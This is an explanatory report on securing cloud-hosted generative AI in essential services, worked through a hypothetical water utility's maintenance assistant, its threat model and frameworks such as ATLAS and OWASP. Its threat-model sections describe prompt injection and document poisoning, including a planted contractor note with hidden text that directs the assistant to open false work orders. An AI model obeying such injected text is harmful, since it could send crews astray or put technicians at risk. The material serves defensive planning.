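# Securing cloud-hosted generative AI in critical infrastructure and national-interest sectors

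## Generative AI in the cloud, essential services and the division of security duties

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request. Many organisations rent it through the cloud, where another company owns the computers and the model, and the customer reaches them over a network and pays by use. Operators of power, water, transport, health and other essential services increasingly use such software to search technical records, draft reports and schedule maintenance.

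Securing cloud-hosted generative AI in essential services combines two older problems. Cloud customers have to know which protections the provider supplies and which they must supply themselves, and operators of physical plants have to keep faults in office software from affecting pumps and switchgear. Generative AI complicates both problems because it takes instructions in ordinary language, can give different answers to the same question, and in some applications can also take actions. Specialists disagree about whether to extend existing controls, write new specifications for AI, restrict it to giving advice, or enforce technical limits on its actions.

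### Models, documents and tools

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that generates text in response to the text it receives, called a prompt. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. To produce an answer, the computer breaks the prompt into tokens (short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks), uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies note in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that engineers usually build some randomness into the output, and warn that a model can hallucinate, which means fabricate a plausible but false response. A model that answers a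 prompt correctly once may therefore answer the same prompt incorrectly later.

Providers also measure, limit and bill the use of a model in tokens. Cloud services were metered long before LLMs. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard US government definition, lists metering among the essential characteristics of any cloud service. LLMs differ in that the prompt counts as well as the answer, and each model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. An operator with a large archive therefore cannot send all of it with every question.

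Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets round that limit by fetching only the documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model with the question. Beforehand, software cuts the archive into passages and converts each into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts each question in the same way, multiplies its list with each passage's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the passages with the highest totals. *SecGenAI* (Haryanto, Lomempow and colleagues, 2024), a proposed security specification for such systems, describes much the same path from query to answer. When a manual changes, the file and its vectors must be replaced, but the model does not need retraining. The totals measure only similarity, so a superseded manual for the right pump can easily outscore the current one.

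An agent is an application in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text names a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The agent can therefore do only what that software permits.

### One question, from technician to answer

A hypothetical Australian water utility has 300 staff and supplies more than 100,000 connections. Its maintenance crews use an assistant built on a hosted model, which the utility reaches over a network and does not run itself. One provider supplies both the model and the cloud platform. The utility has indexed 40,000 manuals and reports for retrieval. The assistant's only tool opens work orders, the instructions that send a crew to a job. Sensor readings leave the plant through a one-way export, so the assistant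 can use a copy of them but has no path back to the equipment.

A technician signs in and asks why pump 7 is running hot and whether it needs a visit. The application checks who she is and which documents she may see. It searches the index and finds six passages, including a page of the pump manual, last year's inspection report and a contractor's note. It adds the recent bearing temperatures from the exported copy. Then it assembles a prompt containing the utility's standing instructions, her question, the passages, the readings and a description of the work-order tool.

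In a hypothetical but realistic prompt of this kind, the instructions take 400 tokens, the six passages 500 each, the readings and tool description 300 together, and the technician's question 25. The technician therefore wrote less than one per cent of the 3,725 tokens the model receives.

The prompt now travels to the provider. A gateway checks the application's credentials and counts the tokens against the utility's allowance, and serving software runs the model on hardware that other customers may share. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 policy brief, describes gateways and serving software as layers on top of computing, storage, identity and logging services. Each layer can fail in its own way. A flaw that lets one customer's program break out of its container needs a different repair from a badly configured log, but either can harm the AI service.

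The model returns its output token by token. Here the output contains a request to open a work order. The application checks the request, the maintenance system creates the order and issues a number, and the number goes back to the model in a second prompt. The model then generates the reply shown to the technician, which states that the bearing temperature has risen for nine days, that the manual advises inspection, and that a crew is booked for Thursday.

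### Essential services and the computers that run them

Countries define critical infrastructure in their own laws and policies, but the common idea is assets and services whose loss would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or security. CISC's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI)*, an overview page from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, uses a definition from a 2023 government strategy. It covers facilities, supply chains, information technologies and communication networks whose destruction, degradation or prolonged loss would significantly affect the nation's wellbeing or its defence. The page also stresses that one failure can lead to others. For example, a long and widespread loss of energy could disrupt water and sanitation, telecommunications, food supply, traffic management and banking.

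Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as a controller that opens a valve. Information technology (IT) includes business systems such as payroll. Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to describe how OT and IT connect. The model arranges an organisation's devices and networks in levels, from machinery at the bottom to business systems at the top. CISA and its partners give examples of AI use at each level.

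| Purdue level | What operates there | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | Source of data for training models, mainly predictive ones, or for identifying significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate a process automatically | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
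| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems and operators' screens | Mainly predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, and historians, which store plant readings over time | Mainly predictive models that forecast maintenance needs; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
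| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | IT for corporate processes and decisions | LLMs and agents that improve workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, for instance to detect threats |

A predictive model here takes in numbers and produces a forecast or a classification, such as "this bearing will probably fail within a month". According to the guidance, such models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where the LLMs may work on data exported from the plant. The invented assistant follows this pattern. Pump 7's thermometer is at level 0, its past readings are stored in a historian at level 3, and the assistant works above the one-way export.

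"Typically" is the agencies' own judgement, and their table lists established and potential uses together without counting either. The line is also less clear than it looks, because the level 3 entry on recommendations to operators covers AI models in general, not only predictive ones. The guidance reports elsewhere that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it. An operator could therefore acquire AI at the lower levels by buying a new controller, without deciding to put it there.

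### Assets in law and technologies on a list

Discussions of "critical" AI in Australia often confuse a law about assets with a policy list about technologies. The law is the federal *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, which covered eleven sectors as it stood on 4 June 2026, from energy and water to space technology. An asset is not critical merely because it belongs to one of these sectors, since the Act defines each class of critical asset separately. A critical water asset, for example, is one or more systems that a single utility manages and that serve at least 100,000 water connections or 100,000 sewerage connections.

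The invented utility passes that test. As the licence holder it is the "responsible entity", and CISC's *SOCI Act 2018 for water and sewerage* sets out its duties. The utility must give ownership and operating information to a government register, report cyber incidents, and maintain and comply with a written risk management program. It must also notify any outside company that stores or processes business critical data for it. Such data includes information about systems needed to operate the asset, so pump manuals and inspection reports very probably qualify. If they do, the utility must tell the assistant's provider as soon as practicable that it is handling business critical data.

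It is harder to say how much of the cloud side is regulated. Under the Australian Government's Act, a data storage system that the utility owns or operates becomes part of the water asset if it serves that asset, holds business critical data, and is exposed to hazards that could also affect the asset. An index that the utility runs on rented storage might count. The provider's own equipment is a separate critical asset only if the provider knowingly uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve such customers with such data, and a model service open to thousands of unrelated businesses may well not meet that test. The Act also excludes assets to the extent that they are outside Australia, except for certain satellites and submarine cables. Mell and Grance observe that cloud customers generally do not know exactly where their resources are, though they may be able to choose a country or a data centre,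 a choice that has legal as well as technical consequences for this utility.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest* names seven fields, including AI, quantum technologies, biotechnologies and clean energy. The list is meant to coordinate government activity, attract investment and talent, and guide international partnerships, and the department states that it will not use the list to regulate or control the technologies. Its entry on AI technologies gives text generation as an example technology and virtual assistants as an example application, so the maintenance assistant belongs to a listed field, but this creates no security duty. The utility falls under the Act because of its water network, although water supply is not one of the seven fields.

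Critical infrastructure overlaps somewhat with the national-interest sectors, the fields the government singles out as important. University research that is critical to defence or another critical sector can make an asset critical under the Act, and some of that research will concern listed technologies. But a start-up that builds quantum sensors may work in a national-interest sector without owning a critical infrastructure asset. Haryanto and colleagues wrote their specification for the listed technologies, so it does not by itself establish what the Act requires of a utility.

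### Availability, integrity, confidentiality

Security specialists usually describe what they protect under three headings. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information. Integrity means information and systems stay accurate and free of unauthorised change. Availability means authorised people can use the information and systems when they need them. The Act adds a fourth, reliability, when it lists the impacts of a hazard or incident on an asset.

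Availability and physical safety often come first in OT, whereas confidentiality often dominates in an office. A company that finds an intruder in its mail server can switch the server off, but a water utility cannot do the same with its pumps, because customers and possibly firefighters need the water pressure and an abrupt shutdown can itself do damage. Integrity in a plant also has physical consequences, since a false chlorine reading can lead to a wrong dose. CISA and its partners reserve the word "safety" for physical safety and give dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples of systems that can hurt people or property.

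The agencies' table of AI risks seems to put availability above confidentiality, although they do not say so outright. Eight of its ten entries list safety or availability among the effects on OT, and none lists disclosure of information. But elsewhere in the document, the agencies describe network diagrams, asset inventories and safety-related information as having high and lasting value to adversaries.

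The usual OT ordering may not hold for the invented assistant. If the assistant is down for a day, technicians go back to searching for manuals by hand and the water supply continues. If someone copies the 40,000 documents, the utility cannot undo the disclosure, and the network layout they reveal will not change for years. Integrity also matters, because a technician may follow a wrong instruction while standing next to live equipment.

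### Who secures what

An organisation that runs its computer systems on its own premises is responsible for securing all of them. When it moves to the cloud, it divides that work with the provider under the shared responsibility model. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), holds both sides accountable and warns that the customer's share varies greatly with the type of service it buys.

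Mell and Grance distinguish types of cloud service by what the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing, storage and networks, and controls the operating systems and the software it installs on them. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating systems, and the customer controls its own applications and perhaps some settings of the environment that hosts them. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application and controls little beyond a few settings.

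The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sorts generative AI applications into the same types, and Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides an AI system into layers. The platform layer holds the infrastructure, the model and built-in safety controls such as content filters. The application layer is what someone builds on top, with its data sources and plug-ins. The usage layer is how people use the result and who oversees them. Put together, the two schemes give roughly this division:

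| Service type | AI example | What the provider secures | What the operator secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The operator runs its own model on rented machines | Buildings, hardware and the underlying cloud | Model, data, application and usage |
| Platform | The operator builds an application on a hosted model | The above, plus operating systems, the model and its built-in filters | Application, connected data, tools and usage |
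| Software | Staff use a ready-made assistant | Nearly everything technical | Settings, access, data and usage |

Microsoft sells all of these services and describes its own products, so an operator with another provider has to check that provider's contract. The Center for Internet Security's *Shared Responsibility for Cloud Security* says that customers are always responsible for protecting their data, whichever type of service they buy. Microsoft likewise leaves customers of its finished assistants to secure the data they provide or generate. The customer's share matters because many cloud breaches come from misconfiguration in customers' accounts, according to NSA's *Top Ten Cloud Security Mitigation Strategies*, though the agency gives no figure for this claim.

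The hypothetical utility has bought a platform service. On an ordinary platform, it would not control the operating system, but it could read its own application's code to work out what the application would do. With a hosted model, it is much less able to do this, because a large part of the assistant's behaviour depends on weights that the provider holds and the utility can neither inspect nor retrain. Some providers sell a service that adjusts a copy of a model to a customer's examples, but the customer still does not see the weights. The utility does control the standing instructions, the index, each user's permissions, what the work-order tool will accept, and whether staff may rely on an answer without checking it.

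Suppose the assistant gives a technician the wrong shutdown sequence for pump 7. If the index still held a superseded manual, the fault lies in the application layer and the utility can correct it the same day. If the manual was current and the model reproduced it incorrectly, the fault lies in the platform layer. The utility can test for more such errors, stop staff from using the assistant for shutdown procedures, complain to the provider or change models, but it cannot repair the model itself. If the utility's rules required the technician to check the sequence against the manual and she did not, it is a usage failure, which no contract with a provider will cover. In all three cases, the utility is still the responsible entity for the water network.

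## Threat models: what an attacker can reach and what follows

Someone could also deliberately give the technician a wrong shutdown sequence for pump 7. For example, malware on a contractor's laptop might alter his reports before he files them, and the assistant would then retrieve the altered text alongside the genuine manual. To judge how serious this risk is to the utility, its security staff need a threat model, a structured account of what they protect, who might attack it, by what route and with what effect. CISA and its partner agencies recommend threat modelling to organisations that adopt AI agents.

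### Assets and trust boundaries

The utility's assets include its 40,000 documents, the work-order system, its crews' time, its login accounts and keys, the money that pays for tokens, and the accuracy of what technicians read before they start work. The pumps are at risk only indirectly. Because the export is one-way, even an attacker with complete control of the assistant could not stop pump 7 directly and would have to persuade a person to do it.

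A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes from one party's control to another's, so the receiver has to decide how far to trust it. Data crosses a trust boundary when staff type questions, when the utility indexes documents, when the prompt goes to the provider and the output comes back, and when some of that output becomes a request to the work-order system. Sensor readings cross one when they leave the plant, and outside code crosses one when a developer installs an update.

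Many documents in the index come from manufacturers and contractors, but they look like the utility's own, so the boundary around the index is easy to overlook. In the prompt about pump 7, the contractor's note is twenty times as long as the technician's question. The application can label the note as reference material, but the model processes the label, the utility's instructions and the note as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that process guarantees that the model will follow only the utility's instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's.

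### Routes into the assistant

Cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK and Australia warned in guidance that every component of an agent system gives attackers another way in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The utility's assistant already has many such routes, even with only one tool.

Anyone who can sign in as a technician can ask for documents that the technician has no reason to read. The damage depends on where the utility enforces permissions. If the application searches only the documents this user is allowed to see, a cleverly worded request won't reveal the others, because the model never receives them. If the application searches everything and relies on the system prompt to tell the model to withhold restricted material, such a request may succeed.

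Planting a document takes more preparation but can affect every member of staff. The search keeps six passages, so a planted one only has to beat the sixth-highest similarity score. An attacker who can guess how technicians ask about hot pumps can write a passage that closely resembles their questions. The passage then stays in the index until somebody removes it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* points out that text injected into a RAG store affects every later interaction that reads from that store. The index is also worth stealing, because RAG systems usually keep the text of each passage next to its vector, so a copy of the index is in effect a copy of the documents.

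An attacker would gain much more by compromising the hosted model, but would first have to breach the provider. By altering the model there, or by breaking tenant isolation (the separation of customers who share the same cloud hardware or software), the attacker might change answers or read prompts for many customers at once. The utility could not examine the weights and would notice odd answers at most.

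The work-order tool turns the model's text into orders that crews act on. An attacker could use it to send crews to healthy pumps, leaving nobody for a failing one. The attacker could also put a false instruction in the order itself, and a crew will probably trust a numbered work order more than a chat reply.

The application also has its own account, a machine identity that the index and the work-order system accept. This account must be able to read every document that any user may see, so it has more access than any single technician. The entry on moving through a victim's network in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

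With each request, the application sends a secret string, called an access key, to prove to the provider that the utility is the customer. Anyone who copies the key can run the model at the utility's expense. Amazon's threat researchers recorded a large campaign of this kind in October and November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The thieves used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. A model key alone does not give access to the index, but if developers store the secrets for both in one configuration file, anyone who obtains that file can reach both.

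Third parties wrote much of the application's code, such as the libraries that split documents into passages or connect to the provider. A malicious update to any of this code would run with the application's permissions. The Vanguard USA reports an FBI account of a supply-chain compromise involving customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which gave attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants. That case concerned a backup service, but an AI application depends on suppliers in the same way.

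An attacker with one stolen login could also run a script that drives up the utility's bill or uses up the allowance that all the technicians share. The utility pays for the whole prompt, so when a technician asks the question about pump 7, it pays for 149 times as many input tokens as the technician typed, plus the output.

### One altered note in three classifications

Published classifications help security staff check whether they have missed an attack route. Of the three that specialists cite most often for this kind of system, ATLAS covers what attackers do, the OWASP Top 10 covers weaknesses in applications, and MAESTRO covers the parts of an agent system.

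MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, arranges ATLAS by tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. Release 2026.07 has sixteen tactics. MITRE links all but two of them, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it, to counterparts in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Most of the aims in an attack on AI are therefore familiar, such as stealing credentials or getting data out, even where the techniques are new.

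ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, from lowest to highest, as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. In the 2026 release, searching a company's technical blogs for details of its AI is Feasible, while acquiring publicly available models, datasets and similar material is Realized. The grades help a utility with a small security team decide which techniques to prepare for first.

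Analysts use the ATLAS catalogue to compare incidents. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks. But each ATLAS tactic describes an adversary's goal, so the catalogue does not cover model errors that involve no attacker, such as an incorrect shutdown sequence. A general catalogue also cannot establish which technique would do the most harm to a particular water utility.

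The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes its Top 10 for LLM Applications for developers. The list ranks weaknesses that they can fix or contain, including failures that need no attacker. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the August 2026 edition. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and then excessive agency, which means that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Supply chain risks are fourth and poisoned data or models fifth. Sixth is unbounded consumption, which covers requests that exhaust a service or its owner's budget, and seventh is misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the vectors used for retrieval, and failure to check the model's output before other software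 uses it.

OWASP (2026) based the ranking on both expert opinion and thousands of real incidents, and the two sometimes disagree sharply. Prompt injection would not make the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach public databases. This may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, and the count alone is not enough to tell which is true. Invicti reports the opposite pattern for misinformation, which practitioners rank near the bottom but which is near the top of the incident record. Misinformation is a greater risk for the maintenance assistant than its seventh place suggests, because a believable wrong instruction is among the worst things the assistant can produce.

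MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent software, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider environment in which agents and people interact. A team using MAESTRO examines each layer and how problems in one spread to another, but the framework does not rank threats by frequency.

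The contractor's altered note belongs in all three. Suppose it contains hidden text telling the assistant to open ten urgent work orders.

| Classification | Where the altered note fits | What the utility can do with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Prompt injection, technique AML.T0051 | Trace what the attacker does before and after, and choose where to detect him |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | Prompt injection (1), and excessive agency (3) if the tool accepts ten orders without question | Tell developers which weaknesses to fix |
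| MAESTRO | Layers 2 and 3 for the planted text, 6 and 7 for the resulting action | Assign each part of the problem to the staff who run it |

The layer numbers follow a mapping in *Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (Rashid, Gurung and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for securing cloud AI in power grids. Such mappings involve judgement. The paper gives text planted in a retrieval store the same ATLAS code as poisoned training data and reserves AML.T0051 for prompt injection, but the altered note fits both categories. Its OWASP codes come from the 2025 edition, where number 6 is excessive agency. Number 6 in the 2026 edition is unbounded consumption, so a reader who doesn't check the edition may prepare for the wrong risk.

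Rashid and colleagues also argue that no AI security framework checks data against the physics of the plant. They have an interest in making this argument because they propose a design that does so, but the point applies to the example. The utility could not learn from any of the three classifications that a pump bearing cannot cool from 90 degrees to 20 in one second, whereas a maintenance engineer would know at once that such a reading was false.

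### How much access each attack needs

The same paper sorts attackers into three tiers by their access. A tier 1 attacker has lasting access to a source of data, such as a hacked controller in a substation, and can feed in false values slowly enough to avoid an alarm. A tier 2 attacker controls a stage in developing or distributing the model or its software, for example through a stolen account on a site where developers download code, and can substitute a harmful version before anyone installs it. A tier 3 attacker can only send requests to the model's interface.

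In the water utility, the contractor with the infected laptop is a more likely tier 1 attacker than someone who has tampered with a sensor. He supplies documents instead of readings and needs no access to the plant. Rashid and colleagues include this kind of attack, injection into retrieval databases, among the tier 1 threats. Tier 2 covers anyone who takes over the account of a programmer whose library the assistant uses, or who tampers with the model at the provider. Because the assistant is not open to the public, tier 3 consists of the utility's staff and anyone who has obtained their passwords.

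The tier numbers describe an attacker's access, not the danger they pose. A tier 3 employee who wants revenge may do more harm than a hacked sensor. The scheme also has no tier for an attacker who steals the utility's cloud administrator account. This attacker is not feeding in data and need not touch the development pipeline, but can do far more than send requests, and the paper defines tier 3 as having no privileged access to the infrastructure. The utility would benefit from a fourth tier for control of the running system, since government agencies have repeatedly found real intrusions that began with stolen credentials.

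### Who attacks, and with what

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which language models automate stages of an intrusion. MeriTalk reports that the agency had responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI among the frameworks. It did not identify the federal agencies affected or give the number of incidents, so operators cannot tell from the alert how common these attacks are.

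CISA also stated that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" attackers use, or the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks instead increase the speed and scale of attacks, so more organisations are attacked by more paths. CISA therefore recommends familiar measures: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching the riskiest flaws first, using phishing-resistant login methods, limiting permissions, segmenting networks, and practising incident response.

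Google's threat researchers likewise found that attackers still break in the same ways, such as through compromised credentials and unpatched systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts less weight on software flaws and more on leaked or default credentials, weak APIs and misconfigured infrastructure, according to the magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI alert covered by The Vanguard USA, and the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations.

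Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers dangerous, which seems at first to contradict CISA. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques is therefore a weak indicator of skill. The article also reports that the share of attackers Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic used its own scoring system and included only cases it could document in detail, so the sample may not represent attackers generally.

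The two positions are compatible. An attack can use only known techniques, with software chaining them together for someone who could not have done it alone. The utility's list of routes therefore still holds, but the utility can no longer dismiss a route on the grounds that only an expert would try it. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, draws a similar conclusion for smaller organisations in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). He argues that skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, whereas agents are cheap enough to search anyone's forgotten websites and old interfaces. He offers no measurements, but a utility with 300 staff should take his argument seriously.

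In its technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (20 November 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) finds that AI has let attackers magnify the reach and impact of traditional attacks. It gives two examples, both from industry reporting. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used stolen credentials and several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. In June, an attacker used AI agents to test malware against different security products. GAO also reviewed literature, interviewed specialists and convened a meeting of experts, but it did not count attacks, so the assessment supports only CISA's general account.

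GAO also lists 16 policy options to choose from. They include a rule-based or manual fallback for critical cybersecurity functions, and human authorisation for consequential actions that AI initiates. These options concern AI that defends networks. An operator could apply the same ideas to a maintenance assistant, but GAO did not assess that use.

Some attackers do not need AI. Pro-Russia hacktivists have broken into OT through remote-access screens with default or weak passwords, disrupted essential services and forced operators into manual procedures, according to a government advisory summarised in *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Target Global Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn* (Smith, 2025). Groups linked to Beijing embed themselves in critical infrastructure, including OT, so that they can disrupt it at a time they choose, a senior CISA official says in Executive Gov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag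 China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026). Such a group might value the utility's network diagrams more than any ransom. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) also lists campaigns against US water utilities among the additions to the October 2026 edition of ATT&CK.

All these attackers would threaten the utility even if it had never bought an assistant. Attacks made with AI and attacks on an operator's AI are separate problems that need partly separate controls. Multifactor authentication can block a login with a stolen password, whether a person or an agent tries it, but it does nothing about a contractor's note that an attacker has altered using an ordinary text editor. Guidance that the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released around 1 May 2026 covers the operator's own agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the guidance's five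 groups of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

A single incident can involve both an attack on an AI system and the use of AI to carry it out. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the security company Tenable, reports that JADEPUFFER, which Tenable calls the first documented agentic threat actor, got in through a platform for building AI workflows and then extorted its victim over a database. The key thieves that Amazon recorded also used AI to attack their victims' AI accounts.

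### Ranking the threats to the assistant

The ranking below puts harm to people first, then losses the utility cannot undo, then cost and inconvenience. A threat ranks lower if few attackers could get the access required. There are no public data on how often such attacks happen to assistants like this one, so the order is a judgement.

| Rank | Threat | Access needed | Worst likely consequence |
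|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered or planted document | A way to get one document into the index | A technician follows a false instruction beside live equipment |
| 2 | Theft of the application's own credentials | One badly protected secret | Disclosure of all 40,000 documents, and false work orders |
| 3 | Stolen staff login | One password, if there is no second check | Disclosure of what that person may read, and false work orders |
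| 4 | Malicious code in the application | Control of a supplier's package or the utility's build system | False answers and full disclosure together |
| 5 | Altered model or breach at the provider | Control of the provider's systems | False answers or exposed prompts, for many customers |
| 6 | Stolen key to the model | The key alone | A large bill, and technicians searching manuals by hand |
| 7 | False sensor readings | A foothold in the plant | Wrong maintenance advice |

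The planted document ranks first because it could injure someone and requires very little access. The attacker needs no password and no contact with the utility's network, only a supplier whose files the utility indexes without checking. The same injury can happen without an attacker if the search returns a superseded manual. Requiring technicians to confirm every shutdown sequence against the controlled copy of the manual would guard against both, and if they reliably did so, this threat would rank below credential theft.

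Stealing the application's credentials ranks above stealing a technician's login because it exposes more. The application's account can read the whole index directly, while a thief with a technician's login has to question the assistant and gets at most six passages at a time. Even if every document were a single passage, he would need at least 6,667 questions to see them all, and the log would show them. The two threats are close, however, because passwords are easier to get than machine credentials, and a thief who wants only the network diagrams needs far fewer questions. Either thief could open false work orders, but a dispatcher can question an unexpected order before a crew leaves.

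Malicious code and a breach at the provider could do more damage than either theft. They rank lower only because the attacker must first compromise a supplier, a developer or a large cloud company. A utility that ranked threats by damage alone would put both at the top, along with the planted document. A utility that expects a patient state-linked group to target it should at least move malicious code up, since such a group has the time and resources to prepare.

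An attack using a stolen model key requires little access but ranks sixth, because the water supply does not depend on the assistant and the utility can cancel the key. False sensor readings come last because the water utility's assistant only advises on maintenance, and an attacker who already controls equipment in the plant has more direct ways to do damage. In the power grid that Rashid and colleagues imagine, by contrast, false readings could lead the AI to underestimate demand and unbalance the supply.

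## The view that existing cyber and cloud controls should be extended

Four of the seven threats in that ranking involve stolen credentials or malicious code from a supplier, and the utility had to guard against both long before it bought an assistant. People who want to extend existing controls start from this overlap. They argue that an AI application is software that runs on servers, accepts logins, reads files and calls other programs, so an operator should bring it under the existing security system and adjust that system where AI behaves differently.

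*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and US and allied agencies, advises organisations to handle AI security "within established cyber security frameworks" rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and face many of the same threats. The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners likewise keeps access control, auditing and encryption.

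Another argument for extending existing controls is that security staff are scarce. A utility of 300 people may have two or three who work on security. If AI gets its own rules, risk register and audits, the same people must run both systems, and they will probably run both worse. Intruders may also move between AI and other systems. Someone who steals a technician's password might read her email in the morning and query the AI assistant in the afternoon. A shared login log would show both, whereas separate teams might each see only one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners make a similar point when they warn that information flows continuously between AI and other systems, which makes AI risks hard to isolate.

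The agencies admit that security tools for AI agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. They do not claim that existing controls are enough as they stand, so they differ from the other views partly on how much must be added.

### NIST's overlays and AI profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. An organisation starts with a baseline, a standard selection of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact. It can then apply an overlay, which adapts the selection to a particular technology. An overlay may add controls, change their wording, explain how to apply them, or fill in blanks such as how often to scan for flaws. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the catalogue as a foundation for managing AI risk "using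 methods similar to those required for any type of software".

NIST plans an overview and four volumes of overlays, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI volume in January. In one of its two examples, which resembles the water utility's case, a model analyses sensor data, predicts failures and automates work orders. The model runs either on the organisation's premises or in another company's cloud. NIST assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline.

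The outline covers eleven sample controls. All come from the existing catalogue, though only five are in the moderate baseline. NIST leaves their requirements unchanged and adds an explanation to each. It also fills in the timing that the vulnerability scanning control leaves blank: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. This is decent evidence that the catalogue can be extended to cover AI. But NIST chose the eleven to illustrate a format, and it asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

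The work is running late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. The news list in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still showed only a concept paper and the January outline. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The utility needs the generative volume, which comes after the predictive one, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, an operator that wants to extend the catalogue to an assistant has to do most of the tailoring itself.

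NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is less detailed than the catalogue. It lists outcomes an organisation should reach, under the headings govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through these outcomes and notes what AI changes. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and attacks that use AI, and it assumes the reader already has a cybersecurity program.

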